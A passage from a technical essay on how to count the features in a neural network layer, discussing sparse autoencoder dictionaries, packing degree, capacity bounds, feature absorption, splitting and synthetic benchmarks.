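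Earlier dictionaries for the same Pythia MLP suggest that the effect can be large. Marks (2023) described two in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*. One had 8,192 latents, of which about 7,270 were live, and a penalty of 0.001. The other had four times as many latents but a penalty of 0.003, and only about 5,210 were live. It also preserved the model's predictions less well, recovering 77% of the loss instead of 92%.

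Marks did not calculate F for either dictionary, but F cannot exceed the number of live latents. F for the wider dictionary was therefore at most 5,210 on the text he used, which is below both published values for the later dictionary of the same width.

Marks thought the larger penalty had probably been too strong, judging by the number of dead latents and the loss. He also tentatively thought that the dictionary trained with it had more interpretable latents, so interpretability favoured a different penalty from the one favoured by dead latents and loss. Anthropic's interpretability researchers report in their Transformer Circuits Thread that they choose the penalty that gives the most useful features for later analysis. This is sensible for studying individual features, but it makes the value of F depend partly on what the researchers wanted the dictionary for.

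### Comparisons within one configuration

Bereska and colleagues describe F as a proxy for the complexity of a representation, not a literal feature count. They say that its absolute value depends on the SAE's configuration, but that comparisons between networks remain valid if the configuration is the same. Most of their findings are such comparisons, including those between networks with and without adversarial training.

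In the parity experiments, for instance, F fell by up to half when the networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In a network learning modular arithmetic, F dropped sharply when the network began to solve examples it had not seen. Neither result depends on the absolute value of F being correct.

But using the same settings does not always make a comparison fair. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the penalty term only tenfold. A penalty of 0.1 then has the effect that 0.01 would have on the other network, and in the parity test F was stable at one of those penalties and grew at the other. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling all activations to the same average size before training. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's software has an option for this, and its documentation recommends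 it when the same settings are used across layers and models.

Dictionaries with the same width and training text can still differ in error. The six MLP dictionaries for Pythia-70M leave between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and their average number of active latents ranges from 5 to 160. The MLP with the highest F also has the largest error. Since weaker penalties tended to raise F in the examples above, comparing the layers at equal error would probably increase that MLP's lead, but it could change the order of the others.

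## Counting only relative to a feature list, an accuracy and a decoder

Error budgets, description lengths and effective features are all ways to try to get one number from a trained dictionary. The last proposal counts a layer's features only relative to a feature list, an accuracy and a decoder, so a layer has no single count. Its supporters think the question "how many features does this network have?" is incomplete, like asking how many stars are visible without naming a telescope.

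Templeton and colleagues had a similar doubt about Claude. They had no estimate of how many features it had, "if that's even the right frame!" Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that researchers still lack a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and hoped that further theory would at least bound how many a model can learn. Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty open questions from that agenda and from "Toy Models of Superposition", and marked the question of how many features there are as reformulated. They argue that no one can answer it without first saying whether it concerns the features a layer can represent, those a decoder can read together, those a network can compute, or the entries in a dictionary.

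### The packing degree

For features that a decoder can read together, Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree. They assume that the activation vector h is a weighted sum of M known feature directions:

h = f₁w₁ + … + f_M w_M

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. A decoder takes h and estimates all the values. Its score on feature i is

R²ᵢ = 1 − (average squared error on fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ),

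which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. A set of features qualifies if one decoder from the stated class scores at least 1 − ε on every feature in the set, and if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set. Then

packing degree = (size of the largest qualifying set) / m,

or 0 if no set qualifies. The class might contain only linear decoders, linear decoders followed by a ReLU (like an SAE's encoder), or every possible decoder. The averages in R² depend on the dataset, so a researcher has to state that too.

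The overlap condition excludes layers whose features have perpendicular directions, even if single neurons respond to several features. But it can hide superposition. Suppose a layer has three dimensions, with two features at opposite ends of one axis and two more on their own axes. If the opposed features rarely occur together, a ReLU decoder can read all four features, but only the opposed pair overlaps, so the packing degree is 2/3. If the other two directions tilt very slightly towards each other, the packing degree jumps to 4/3. Counting readable features without the overlap condition would avoid this jump, and a count above m would still imply overlap.

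### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example in the survey has one dimension and two features. Each feature is independently present (1) on a share p of inputs and absent (0) on the rest. The layer stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), while the best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. For p = 0.05:

| Features present | Share of inputs | h | ReLU estimates of f₁ and f₂ | Linear estimate of f₁ |
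|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present, which has probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is at least 1 − ε whenever p ≤ ε/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.1, the limit on p is about 0.09, so at p = 0.05 both features qualify and the packing degree is 2.

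No linear decoder exceeds R² = 1/2 on either feature, however rare the features are, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature. So the packing degree under linear decoders is 0 for any ε below 1/2. The layer and its features are the same in both cases.

The count also depends on the accuracy measure. The linear decoder estimates the features' values poorly, but 0.55 is far above the other three estimates, so a threshold at 0.3 detects the first feature correctly unless both are present. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) likewise treats linear decoding as a search for a threshold that separates active features from inactive ones. By that standard, a linear decoder detects both features well.

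If each feature is present on 30% of inputs instead of 5%, the ReLU decoder's R² falls to 0.57. No decoder can exceed 0.64, because "both" and "neither" give the same activation, so at ε = 0.1 the packing degree is 0 for every class of decoder. Storing both features still gives a lower total squared error with the ReLU decoder (0.18) than storing one feature exactly and guessing the average for the other (0.21). The network can therefore gain from overlap even when the packing degree is 0, and Shi and colleagues define a separate measure for that gain.

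### How many directions fit

Researchers use the word "capacity" for several counts that grow at very different rates:

| What is counted | How the largest possible number grows |
|---|---|
| Directions whose overlaps stay below a fixed limit | Exponentially with m |
| Features one linear map can read, with at most k active at once | Exponentially, at a rate of roughly m/k² |
| Features a network can compute | Roughly with the square of the number of neurons |
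| Latents in a dictionary | As the researcher chooses |

The number of directions is the easiest to estimate. The overlap of two directions can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. With N random directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap between a typical direction and any other is slightly below √(2 ln N / m). The formula gives about 0.16 for 16,000 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and only 0.09 for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions.

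In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tried to estimate how much overlap real models tolerate. He compared all pairs of token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for the tokens in its vocabulary, and took the mean overlap plus two standard deviations as the limit. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the limit was 0.0645. He then used gradient descent to spread sets of up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible, and fitted a formula to the remaining overlaps. At Llama's limit, the formula gives about 40 million directions, or nearly 10,000 per dimension.

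This estimate is very uncertain. It extrapolates to over a thousand times more vectors than Guha arranged. His simpler version of the formula fits the same data almost as well but gives 2.2 billion instead of 40 million. Changing the limit to 0.06 or 0.07 would lower the estimate to 16 million or raise it to 130 million. The formula also describes the largest overlap in a set, but some pairs of embeddings exceed the limit used here.

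Guha's result describes only what his optimisation achieved, although he calls it an upper bound. Kerdock codes, a construction from coding theory, give 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 1/64. At the same overlap limit, Guha's formula gives fewer than 10,000. He acknowledges that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

As Guha also points out, even an exact figure would measure how many features the network has room for, rather than how many it has learned. A network with random weights has just as many dimensions and nearly perpendicular embeddings, but it has learned nothing. The formula also gives a higher count when the embeddings overlap more. For a model with 2,048 dimensions and a limit of 0.25, it gives 2 × 10²⁰ directions, which Guha dismisses as meaningless because such a model's embeddings are not close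 to perpendicular.

### Features that one linear map can read

Small overlaps between pairs of directions are not enough if many features are active at once, because their interference can add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs for one linear map to read all M features when at most k are active. They required every estimate to be within ε of the true value, for all such inputs with feature values between −1 and 1. Leaving out constant factors, they proved that

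m = k² log M / ε² is enough, and

m = (k² / log k) log(M/k) is necessary for a fixed ε,

provided ε isn't too small relative to k and M.

Random directions are enough for the first result. If every overlap is below ε/k, k active features can add at most ε to the estimate of another. The second result is harder to prove because the direction the decoder uses to read a feature, called a probe, may differ from the direction that represents it. For a linear map to read the features, each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions can overlap heavily with one another. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and a linear map can still read them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions therefore limits the number of readable features only if the directions and probes all have lengths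 close to 1.

For a fixed k, the number of readable features grows exponentially with m, which supports the idea that superposition can be extensive. But the guarantee is weak at the sparsity of typical SAEs. With the constants from the random construction, guaranteeing that a million features can be read to within 0.5 with 60 active at once takes about 800,000 dimensions. In Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions, the same construction guarantees that accuracy for only four active features. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign, but on most inputs much of it would cancel.

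A more powerful decoder needs far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a method from signal processing, recovers the feature values by searching for a sparse combination that reproduces h. About k log(M/k) dimensions are then enough for exact recovery, again ignoring constants. A single network layer can't run such a search. It can add a bias and a ReLU to a linear map, but Garg and colleagues proved that this makes little difference in the worst case, at least for features that are either present or absent.

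These bounds don't carry over to the packing degree, because R² measures error relative to a feature's variance. A feature present on one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. If its estimate is always off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01, a hundred times the variance, so R² is about −99. Garg and colleagues would still count this feature as read at ε = 0.1.

The two standards give very different counts. Shi and colleagues show that, for M uncorrelated features of equal variance, the total squared error of a linear decoder is at least M − m times that variance. The R² scores of the best linear decoder therefore add up to at most m, so at most m/(1 − ε) features can qualify. At ε = 0.1, the packing degree under linear decoders is at most 1.11 for such features, however sparse they are. If the standard limits absolute error instead, one linear map can read exponentially many features.

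### Features a network can compute

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. It might take the AND of "the text is in French" and "the current word is a name" to detect French names. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many such ANDs at once, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition.

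Their upper limit comes from counting the bits in the network's parameters. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of M′ ANDs, given the right parameters. Specifying one such list takes on the order of M′ log M′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can store only on the order of n² bits. This limits M′ to the order of n²/log n. For 4,096 neurons, ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 1.4 million features.

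Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to the limit. About √M′ log M′ neurons are enough if at most two input features are active at a time. The number of neurons their method needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs, so the method would be impractical with 60.

The 1.4 million limit applies even if the network makes some errors, but it doesn't cap the features in any particular trained network. It concerns an architecture that can be set to compute any list, whereas Llama has to compute only the functions it learned. Shi and colleagues note that a network for one particular function can be smaller. Adler and Shavit add that their sharpest bounds assume a fixed order for the outputs and may overstate the constraint where the order doesn't matter.

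### Finding a list to count against

The main advantage of the packing degree is that it gives a vague question a definite answer. If two researchers agree on the layer, dataset, feature list, accuracy and decoder class, they can disagree only about mathematics or measurement. Because the count depends on the decoder, one layer can have a count of 2 under one decoder and 0 under another, and both counts can be correct.

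The feature list is the difficult part, because trained language models don't come with one. In their survey, Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any trained network. For the same reason, they consider Sharkey and colleagues' question of whether superposition is a true description of trained networks or only a useful one to be still open. Models trained on board games have a partial list, because the rules determine many relevant properties of a position. A researcher could use an SAE's latents as the list, but the list's length would then depend on the dictionary width again.

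A feature list is easy to find for the first vector that Llama 2 7B computes for a token, which is the token's embedding. The features can be "the current token is X" for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, with exactly one active at a time. As long as no two tokens have the same embedding, a decoder that picks the matching one reads every feature perfectly, which gives a packing degree of about 7.8. But this only shows that the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, and we can't infer anything from it about the features in later layers.

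The list also has to exclude redundant features, or the packing degree can be made arbitrarily large. In a two-dimensional layer, for example, we could choose 360 directions one degree apart and define each feature as the activation's component along one of them. The activation is a weighted sum of the 360 directions, and a linear decoder recovers every feature exactly, so the packing degree is 180. The limit of m/(1 − ε) doesn't apply because the features are strongly correlated. Nobody would accept this as evidence of superposition, but ruling it out requires a reason to exclude mixtures of other features. Elhage and colleagues faced the same problem with "cat plus car" when they tried to define a feature.

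With a good list, showing that the packing degree is above 1 would be fairly simple. For Gemma 2 9B, a researcher would need 3,585 overlapping features and one decoder of the stated class that reads them all accurately enough. Showing that the packing degree is at most 1 is much harder, because if one decoder fails, another in the same class might succeed. The researcher would need a proof that covers every allowed decoder. Even that proof would apply only to the listed features, and a longer list might push the packing degree above 1.

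A decoder can also read features that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear map can read every AND of two input features from suitable one-layer networks with random weights. If a list included those ANDs, an untrained network could pass the test for them. Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one would reveal some of these cases, but finding out whether the network relies on a feature requires changing that feature and measuring the effect on the output.

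## Whether the chosen dictionary contains the network's own features

An error budget or a description length can single out one dictionary, and so a definite number of latents. That number counts the layer's features only if the latents correspond to features, and neither criterion establishes that they do. Both rest on the assumption that a dictionary which reconstructs the activations accurately from a short description must have found the directions the network uses. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model, because its true features are unknown, so they have tested it on artificial activations built from features they chose.

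### Artificial activations with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these features. They trained SAEs with the correct width (3,200) and the correct k (20), so the SAEs only had to learn the directions. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

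BatchTopK, an SAE type that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps exactly k latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a second version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The four dictionaries had the same width, the same k and about the same error, so they would count as equally good under a reconstruction budget.

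The task is hard because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so with 20 features present, the interference on any one of them reaches about half a feature's typical strength. By a rough calculation, dozens of absent features look as strong as a typical present one on every input, so an ordinary encoder would often pick the wrong latents even with the right dictionary. But TopK's result in the first version shows that the directions could still be learned.

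*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. Some features are correlated, and about two thirds belong to trees in which a feature can be present only if its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave the dictionaries only 4,096 latents, too few to contain every feature, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well. The test was therefore whether each latent matched a feature.

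The dictionaries that explained the most variance matched the features poorly. They used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, much like the gradient pursuit that Engels and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 9B. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, these dictionaries explained even more variance and matched the features even less well. The authors concluded that matching pursuit had fitted the interference between features.

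The activations contained the information needed to detect the features. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

This casts some doubt on the lower of the two counts for Gemma 2 9B at a budget of 0.25, which came from gradient pursuit. Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to dictionaries already trained with an ordinary encoder, so it can't have made the dictionaries' directions worse. But some of the improvement may still come from latents that fit interference from features other than their own.

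Reconstruction is not always a bad guide. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench too, with these results at k = 20:

| SAE type | Variance explained | Average best cosine similarity with a true feature |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The order is the same in both columns here, but in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs, Matryoshka dictionaries matched the features best despite poor reconstruction. The two groups used different training settings and scores, and their disagreement makes it hard to choose one architecture for counting features.

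### Evidence from real layers

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones on real activations. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents (32 per dimension) and k = 160, a fully trained BatchTopK dictionary explained 85% of the variance. A dictionary whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points explained 79%. An automated score rated its latents almost as easy to interpret, at 0.88 against 0.90. Both dictionaries would meet a loss budget of 0.22, so they would support the same count.

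The second dictionary is only partly random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, which is enough to carry a good deal of information about it. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the dictionary explained at most 57%. The comparison shows that a dictionary can meet a fairly strict budget without any latent pointing closely along a feature, but not that random directions do as well as learned ones.

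In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had a partial list of features for a real network, which is rare. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". In one of the model's attention heads, a 64-dimensional vector encodes both the name to be predicted and the repeated name. The dataset had 216 names.

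SAEs trained on these vectors often had a latent for nearly every name in the first role, but never for more than 22 names in the second. This held across a wide range of penalties and for dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, or 128 per dimension. The only obvious difference between the roles was that the vectors for the first were somewhat longer. When Makelov and colleagues shortened those vectors, more latents for the second role appeared, so the slightly stronger features had kept the SAEs from learning weaker ones.

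### Two clusters and a thousand latents

The same paper gives a simple example in which a dictionary can be far too large. The artificial activations form two round clusters in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Each activation is one of these centres plus random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Most people would say the data have two features, one for each cluster.

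An SAE with only two latents does learn them over a range of sparsity penalties. Makelov and colleagues then built an SAE with 1,000 latents by drawing its directions at random from a scaled copy of the data. The large SAE had the lower training loss at every penalty they tested, up to the point where the two-latent SAE's latents were hardly ever active. SAEs that they trained with many latents also ended up with many active ones. The training objective rewards reconstructing the scatter, which two latents can't do.

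The following analysis is not from Makelov and colleagues, who did not calculate description lengths. Suppose first that the sender must transmit the errors as well as the latents. With no dictionary, the variance averages 1.04 per dimension. Two on-or-off latents, one for each centre, take 1 bit per activation to send and reduce the variance to about 1.00, which shortens the description of the errors by 50 log₂ 1.04 ≈ 2.8 bits. The net saving of 1.8 bits per activation exceeds the 3,200 bits needed to describe the two directions, at 16 bits per number, after fewer than 2,000 activations.

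Adding 1,000 random directions to describe the scatter makes the message longer. On a given activation, the best of them removes about 11% of the scatter, which saves about 8 bits in the errors. But specifying which of the 1,000 it was takes 10 bits, and the sender must also transmit its strength and the dictionary. The two latents therefore do better on this criterion than the thousand. Random scatter of this kind can't be compressed, so no dictionary would save bits by describing it, whatever its width.

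The answer changes if errors within a loss budget add nothing to the description length. The total variance is 104, and two latents can explain at most 5 of it, which leaves at least 95% unexplained. Any budget that allows less error than this, including every one in the earlier examples, excludes the correct dictionary. The dictionary with the shortest description among those that remain would then have latents for scatter. The example is extreme, because in a real layer much of what two latents miss would be other features. But it gives a reason to count errors in the description length instead of setting a budget, even though counting them produced flat minima for Gemma.

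### Absorption

In the cluster example, a larger dictionary at least has a smaller error. With absorption, which arises when one feature never occurs without another, a correct and an incorrect dictionary can have the same width and the same error. Suppose a layer represents "animal" with a unit vector a and "bird" with a perpendicular unit vector b. Its activations are a + b for birds and a for other animals.

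| Input | Latents along a and b | Latents along a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other animal | First latent at 1 | First latent at 1 |
| Bird | Both latents at 1 | Second latent at √2 |
| Total activation on a bird | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. The second uses one latent for a bird instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty on birds by 29%. An SAE's single-layer encoder can compute the second dictionary's activations, since the dot product of the input with a − b is 1 for other animals and 0 for birds. The first latent in this dictionary looks like an animal latent but is inactive on every bird. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such latents as having "systematic gaps".

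*A is for Absorption* named feature absorption and found evidence of it in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models. It attributes absorption to optimising for sparsity when features form a hierarchy, and concludes that changing the SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent it.

No error budget can distinguish the two dictionaries in the table. Both have two latents, so the count is right either way, which suggests that a count may be correct even when some of the features are misidentified. The dictionaries tie exactly only if the strengths of "animal" and "bird" keep a fixed ratio. If the strengths varied independently, the second dictionary would need both latents for most birds or would make errors.

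### What a wrong k does

Every budgeted count is taken at some k, and if k is too low, the correct dictionary can look worse than an incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The features were correlated, and an average of 11 were present per input. An SAE with 50 latents and k = 11 learned all 50 features exactly. With k = 18 it still learned many correct latents, but others were mixtures of features. With k = 5 every latent was affected.

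Five latents can't represent eleven features separately, so training mixes features within latents. Adding a little of one feature to another's latent reduces the average error if the two often occur together, and subtracting a little reduces it if they rarely do. At k = 5 the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the dictionary of true features had 4.88. With a loss budget between those values, the wrong dictionary would qualify and the correct one would not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when k is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training that started from it would move away.

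This is a problem for description length with a fixed error tolerance, because every halving of k shortened the description in the GPT-4 scaling law. The criterion therefore favours the small values of k at which latents mix. The paper makes the related objection that MDL can't choose k for a given width because it compares only dictionaries with nearly equal error. Counting the bits needed to send the errors would avoid this, and in the toy model it should favour k = 11 if the sender transmits the errors precisely enough.

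For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average overlap between latents' directions, because in the toy model this overlap was smallest at the correct k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rises sharply once k falls below about 200, and the latents are also most useful for detecting labelled concepts near that value. Many public SAEs have a k below 100. In one Gemma layer the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of k, so the authors trust the method more for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. The earlier count of 38 latents per dimension for Gemma 2 9B used a k near 60. If the correct k for that model is as high as for Gemma 2 2B, many of the counted latents are probably mixtures.

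### When the most efficient dictionary mixes features

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* asks how general the problem is. It describes a dictionary by three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active latents, not a number of bits. The distortion D is the mean squared error. The third number, polysemanticity, measures how far the latents are from the true features:

P = average over latents of (1 − largest squared cosine with any true feature)

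P is 0 if every latent points along one feature. In the absorption example, the first latent contributes 0 and the second ½, so P = ¼. The paper defines R*(D₀, P₀) as the smallest rate possible with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀.

Its most general theorem is that demanding a lower P can never reduce the rate needed for a given error. This follows directly from the definition, because a stricter limit only removes candidates, and it leaves open whether purity ever costs anything. To show when it does, the paper makes strong assumptions. The features are perpendicular and either present or absent, the SAE has no offsets, and every latent is a plain sum of features. For a dictionary with P = 0, this gives

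D + R = average number of features present,

since each feature that is present either takes up one active latent or adds 1 to the error. A dictionary that mixes features can do better. As an illustration, suppose features 1 and 2 occur together on 10% of inputs and each occurs alone on 2%, while feature 3 occurs alone on 15%:

| Dictionary | Latents | Rate R | Distortion D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2, feature 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
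| Features 1 and 2 combined, feature 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Feature 1, feature 2, feature 3 | 3 | 0.39 | 0 |

The first row has the lowest error that a pure dictionary can reach with two latents, and the mixed dictionary has both a lower error and a lower rate. A budget of 0.05 would therefore give a count of two when there are three features. In general, for k = 2, replacing feature 2's own latent with a combined one reduces the error if feature 2 occurs with feature 1 more often than without it. This condition doesn't require the features to be correlated, and the paper gives an example in which mixing reduces the error even though they are uncorrelated.

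With a third latent, a pure dictionary can have zero error, but at a higher rate. In the absorption example, mixing reduces the rate without adding error, even though there are enough latents for every feature. In both cases the most efficient dictionary mixes features because of how the data are distributed, so better optimisation would not separate them.

The paper tested the tradeoff by training TopK SAEs on 20 features in six dimensions, with an added penalty on mixing. Purer dictionaries had larger errors or more active latents, as predicted. This is useful evidence beyond the theorem's conditions, since 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions. But the dataset is small and artificial, and the theorems concern the best possible dictionaries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that trained SAEs may not reach the optimum for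 which theory predicts merging.

Nobody can calculate P for a language model without knowing its true features, so the tradeoff paper tested whether nine common measures of latent quality behave as P should on public SAEs for Gemma. None clearly did, and for TopK SAEs the automated interpretability score moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons. The test is stricter than the theorem, which limits the best dictionary within each budget and does not apply to individual trained dictionaries. Even so, no established score can certify a dictionary before someone counts its latents.

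### Replies to these results

Defenders of dictionary-based counts can point out that most of these failures are specific to particular training methods. TopK recovered nearly all of the 3,200 features when they were equally common, and BatchTopK recovered all 50 perpendicular features at the right k. Korznikov and colleagues respond that TopK's advantage disappears on real activations, where partly random TopK dictionaries again scored close to trained ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the trained dictionaries may still contain more of the network's features even if the tests can't distinguish them from the partly random ones. The defenders' main difficulty is choosing a method without knowing the true features, given that the two groups ranked Matryoshka first and last on the same benchmark.

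A second reply is to add constraints that rule out bad dictionaries. One candidate is Ayonrinde and colleagues' independent additivity, which lets a person interpret each latent separately, but adding it favors absorption more strongly. With the animal and bird frequencies from their tree example, separate codes for "animal" and "bird" take 0.755 bits per input, while the absorbing dictionary takes 0.573. The tree-shaped code makes the correct dictionary's description very slightly shorter than the absorbing dictionary's, but this advantage disappears if each active latent also needs several bits for its strength.

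Matryoshka SAEs have a different constraint: the first few latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own. If the animal latent came first and were inactive on birds, bird inputs would get no reconstruction at that stage, so training discourages this gap. However, the single direction that best reconstructs both kinds of animal is tilted towards the bird direction, and its cosine with the true animal direction is only 0.85. The constraint therefore reduces absorption but mixes some of the bird direction into the animal latent.

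The third reply is that a trained network has no list of true features to compare a dictionary against, whereas in artificial data the true features are the ones the researcher used to generate the activations. If two properties always occur together in the same proportions, the network's activations contain only their sum, and one latent describes the pair completely. A network may also have merged properties that are merely correlated, in which case a "mixed" latent would be correct.

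This reply is hard to refute from activations alone, because both dictionaries in the absorption example fit them perfectly. The network's later layers could provide evidence. If they use the direction a to identify animals, removing a from a bird's activation should weaken the model's behaviour related to animals in general but not its behaviour specific to birds. If they respond only to the combined direction, both should weaken.

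## Whether the count stops growing as the dictionary widens

Researchers can't check a language model's latents against a list of true features, but they can keep widening the dictionary and count the live latents. If that number levelled off at, say, 20,000, the layer would have a natural count. The exact loss budget would then matter little, because any budget strict enough to reach the plateau would give about the same count. If the number keeps growing with the width, a count mostly reflects the resolution at which the researcher stopped.

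The number of live latents in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet was still growing at 12 million. Some of the growth came from new features and some from feature splitting.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

To separate the two kinds of growth, Leask and colleagues transplanted latents between their GPT-2 small dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They compared each latent in a wider dictionary with the most similar direction in a narrower one, and called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

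In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compare the two narrowest dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the wider dictionary's latents, 657 were novel, and adding these to the narrower dictionary one at a time reduced the error in 628 cases. Adding one of the other 879, called reconstruction latents, raised the error in 598 cases because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the narrower dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responded to words like "suggest" and "note".

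Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full step from 768 to 1,536 latents cut it by 18%, so new information seems to account for about half of the improvement. But the comparison isn't at equal sparsity, because the expanded dictionary had 53 active latents per input, compared with 35 for the original.

Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure for each doubling up to 12,288 latents and found novel latents every time, so each of the narrower dictionaries was incomplete. A complete dictionary could still exist at some greater width, since they studied only two language models and no very wide dictionaries.

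The same method gives a rough test of whether near-duplicates explain the growing count. Bussmann and Leask started with the narrowest dictionary and went through the wider ones in order, adding only latents whose cosine similarity to every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. The two narrowest dictionaries gave a pool of 1,425 latents, which grew to 40,214 when they included dictionaries up to 49,152 wide. The pool grew 28-fold while the maximum width grew 32-fold, so discarding near-duplicates did not make the count level off.

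Some of those 40,214 are probably still splits. In the discussion below their post, the researchers mention that one weekday latent in the narrowest dictionary became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152. They add that the original latent's direction was close to the average of the new latents' directions. The average of seven perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.38 with each of them, so a threshold of 0.7 can label a split latent as novel. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

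### Latents made of other latents

Because training rewards having fewer latents active at once, a wider dictionary can also combine features, for example by using one latent for blue squares instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second dictionary, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

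The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the 49,152 directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than 10% of the variance of an unrelated direction in 768 dimensions, so the latents clearly share much structure. The parts it found also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore have smaller parts and are not atomic.

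The layer may still have more than 2,304 features, because the other 45% of the variance could contain whatever is specific to Einstein. A wider meta-SAE would probably explain more of that variance, so we would again have to choose a width. As with absorption, we could tell whether the network treats Einstein as a separate feature only by looking at its later layers, but the meta-SAE uses only the directions.

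These results leave no obvious width at which to stop, because narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is likely to give a unique, complete and atomic list of features, and they are uncertain whether such a list exists.

### Curved features

A weekday latent might stop splitting once there are seven latents, but years, temperatures and colours have no natural limit. Networks often represent this kind of concept as a curve or surface, called a manifold, in a space of a few dimensions. A dictionary can cover the manifold with ever narrower latents, as SAEs did with curve orientations.

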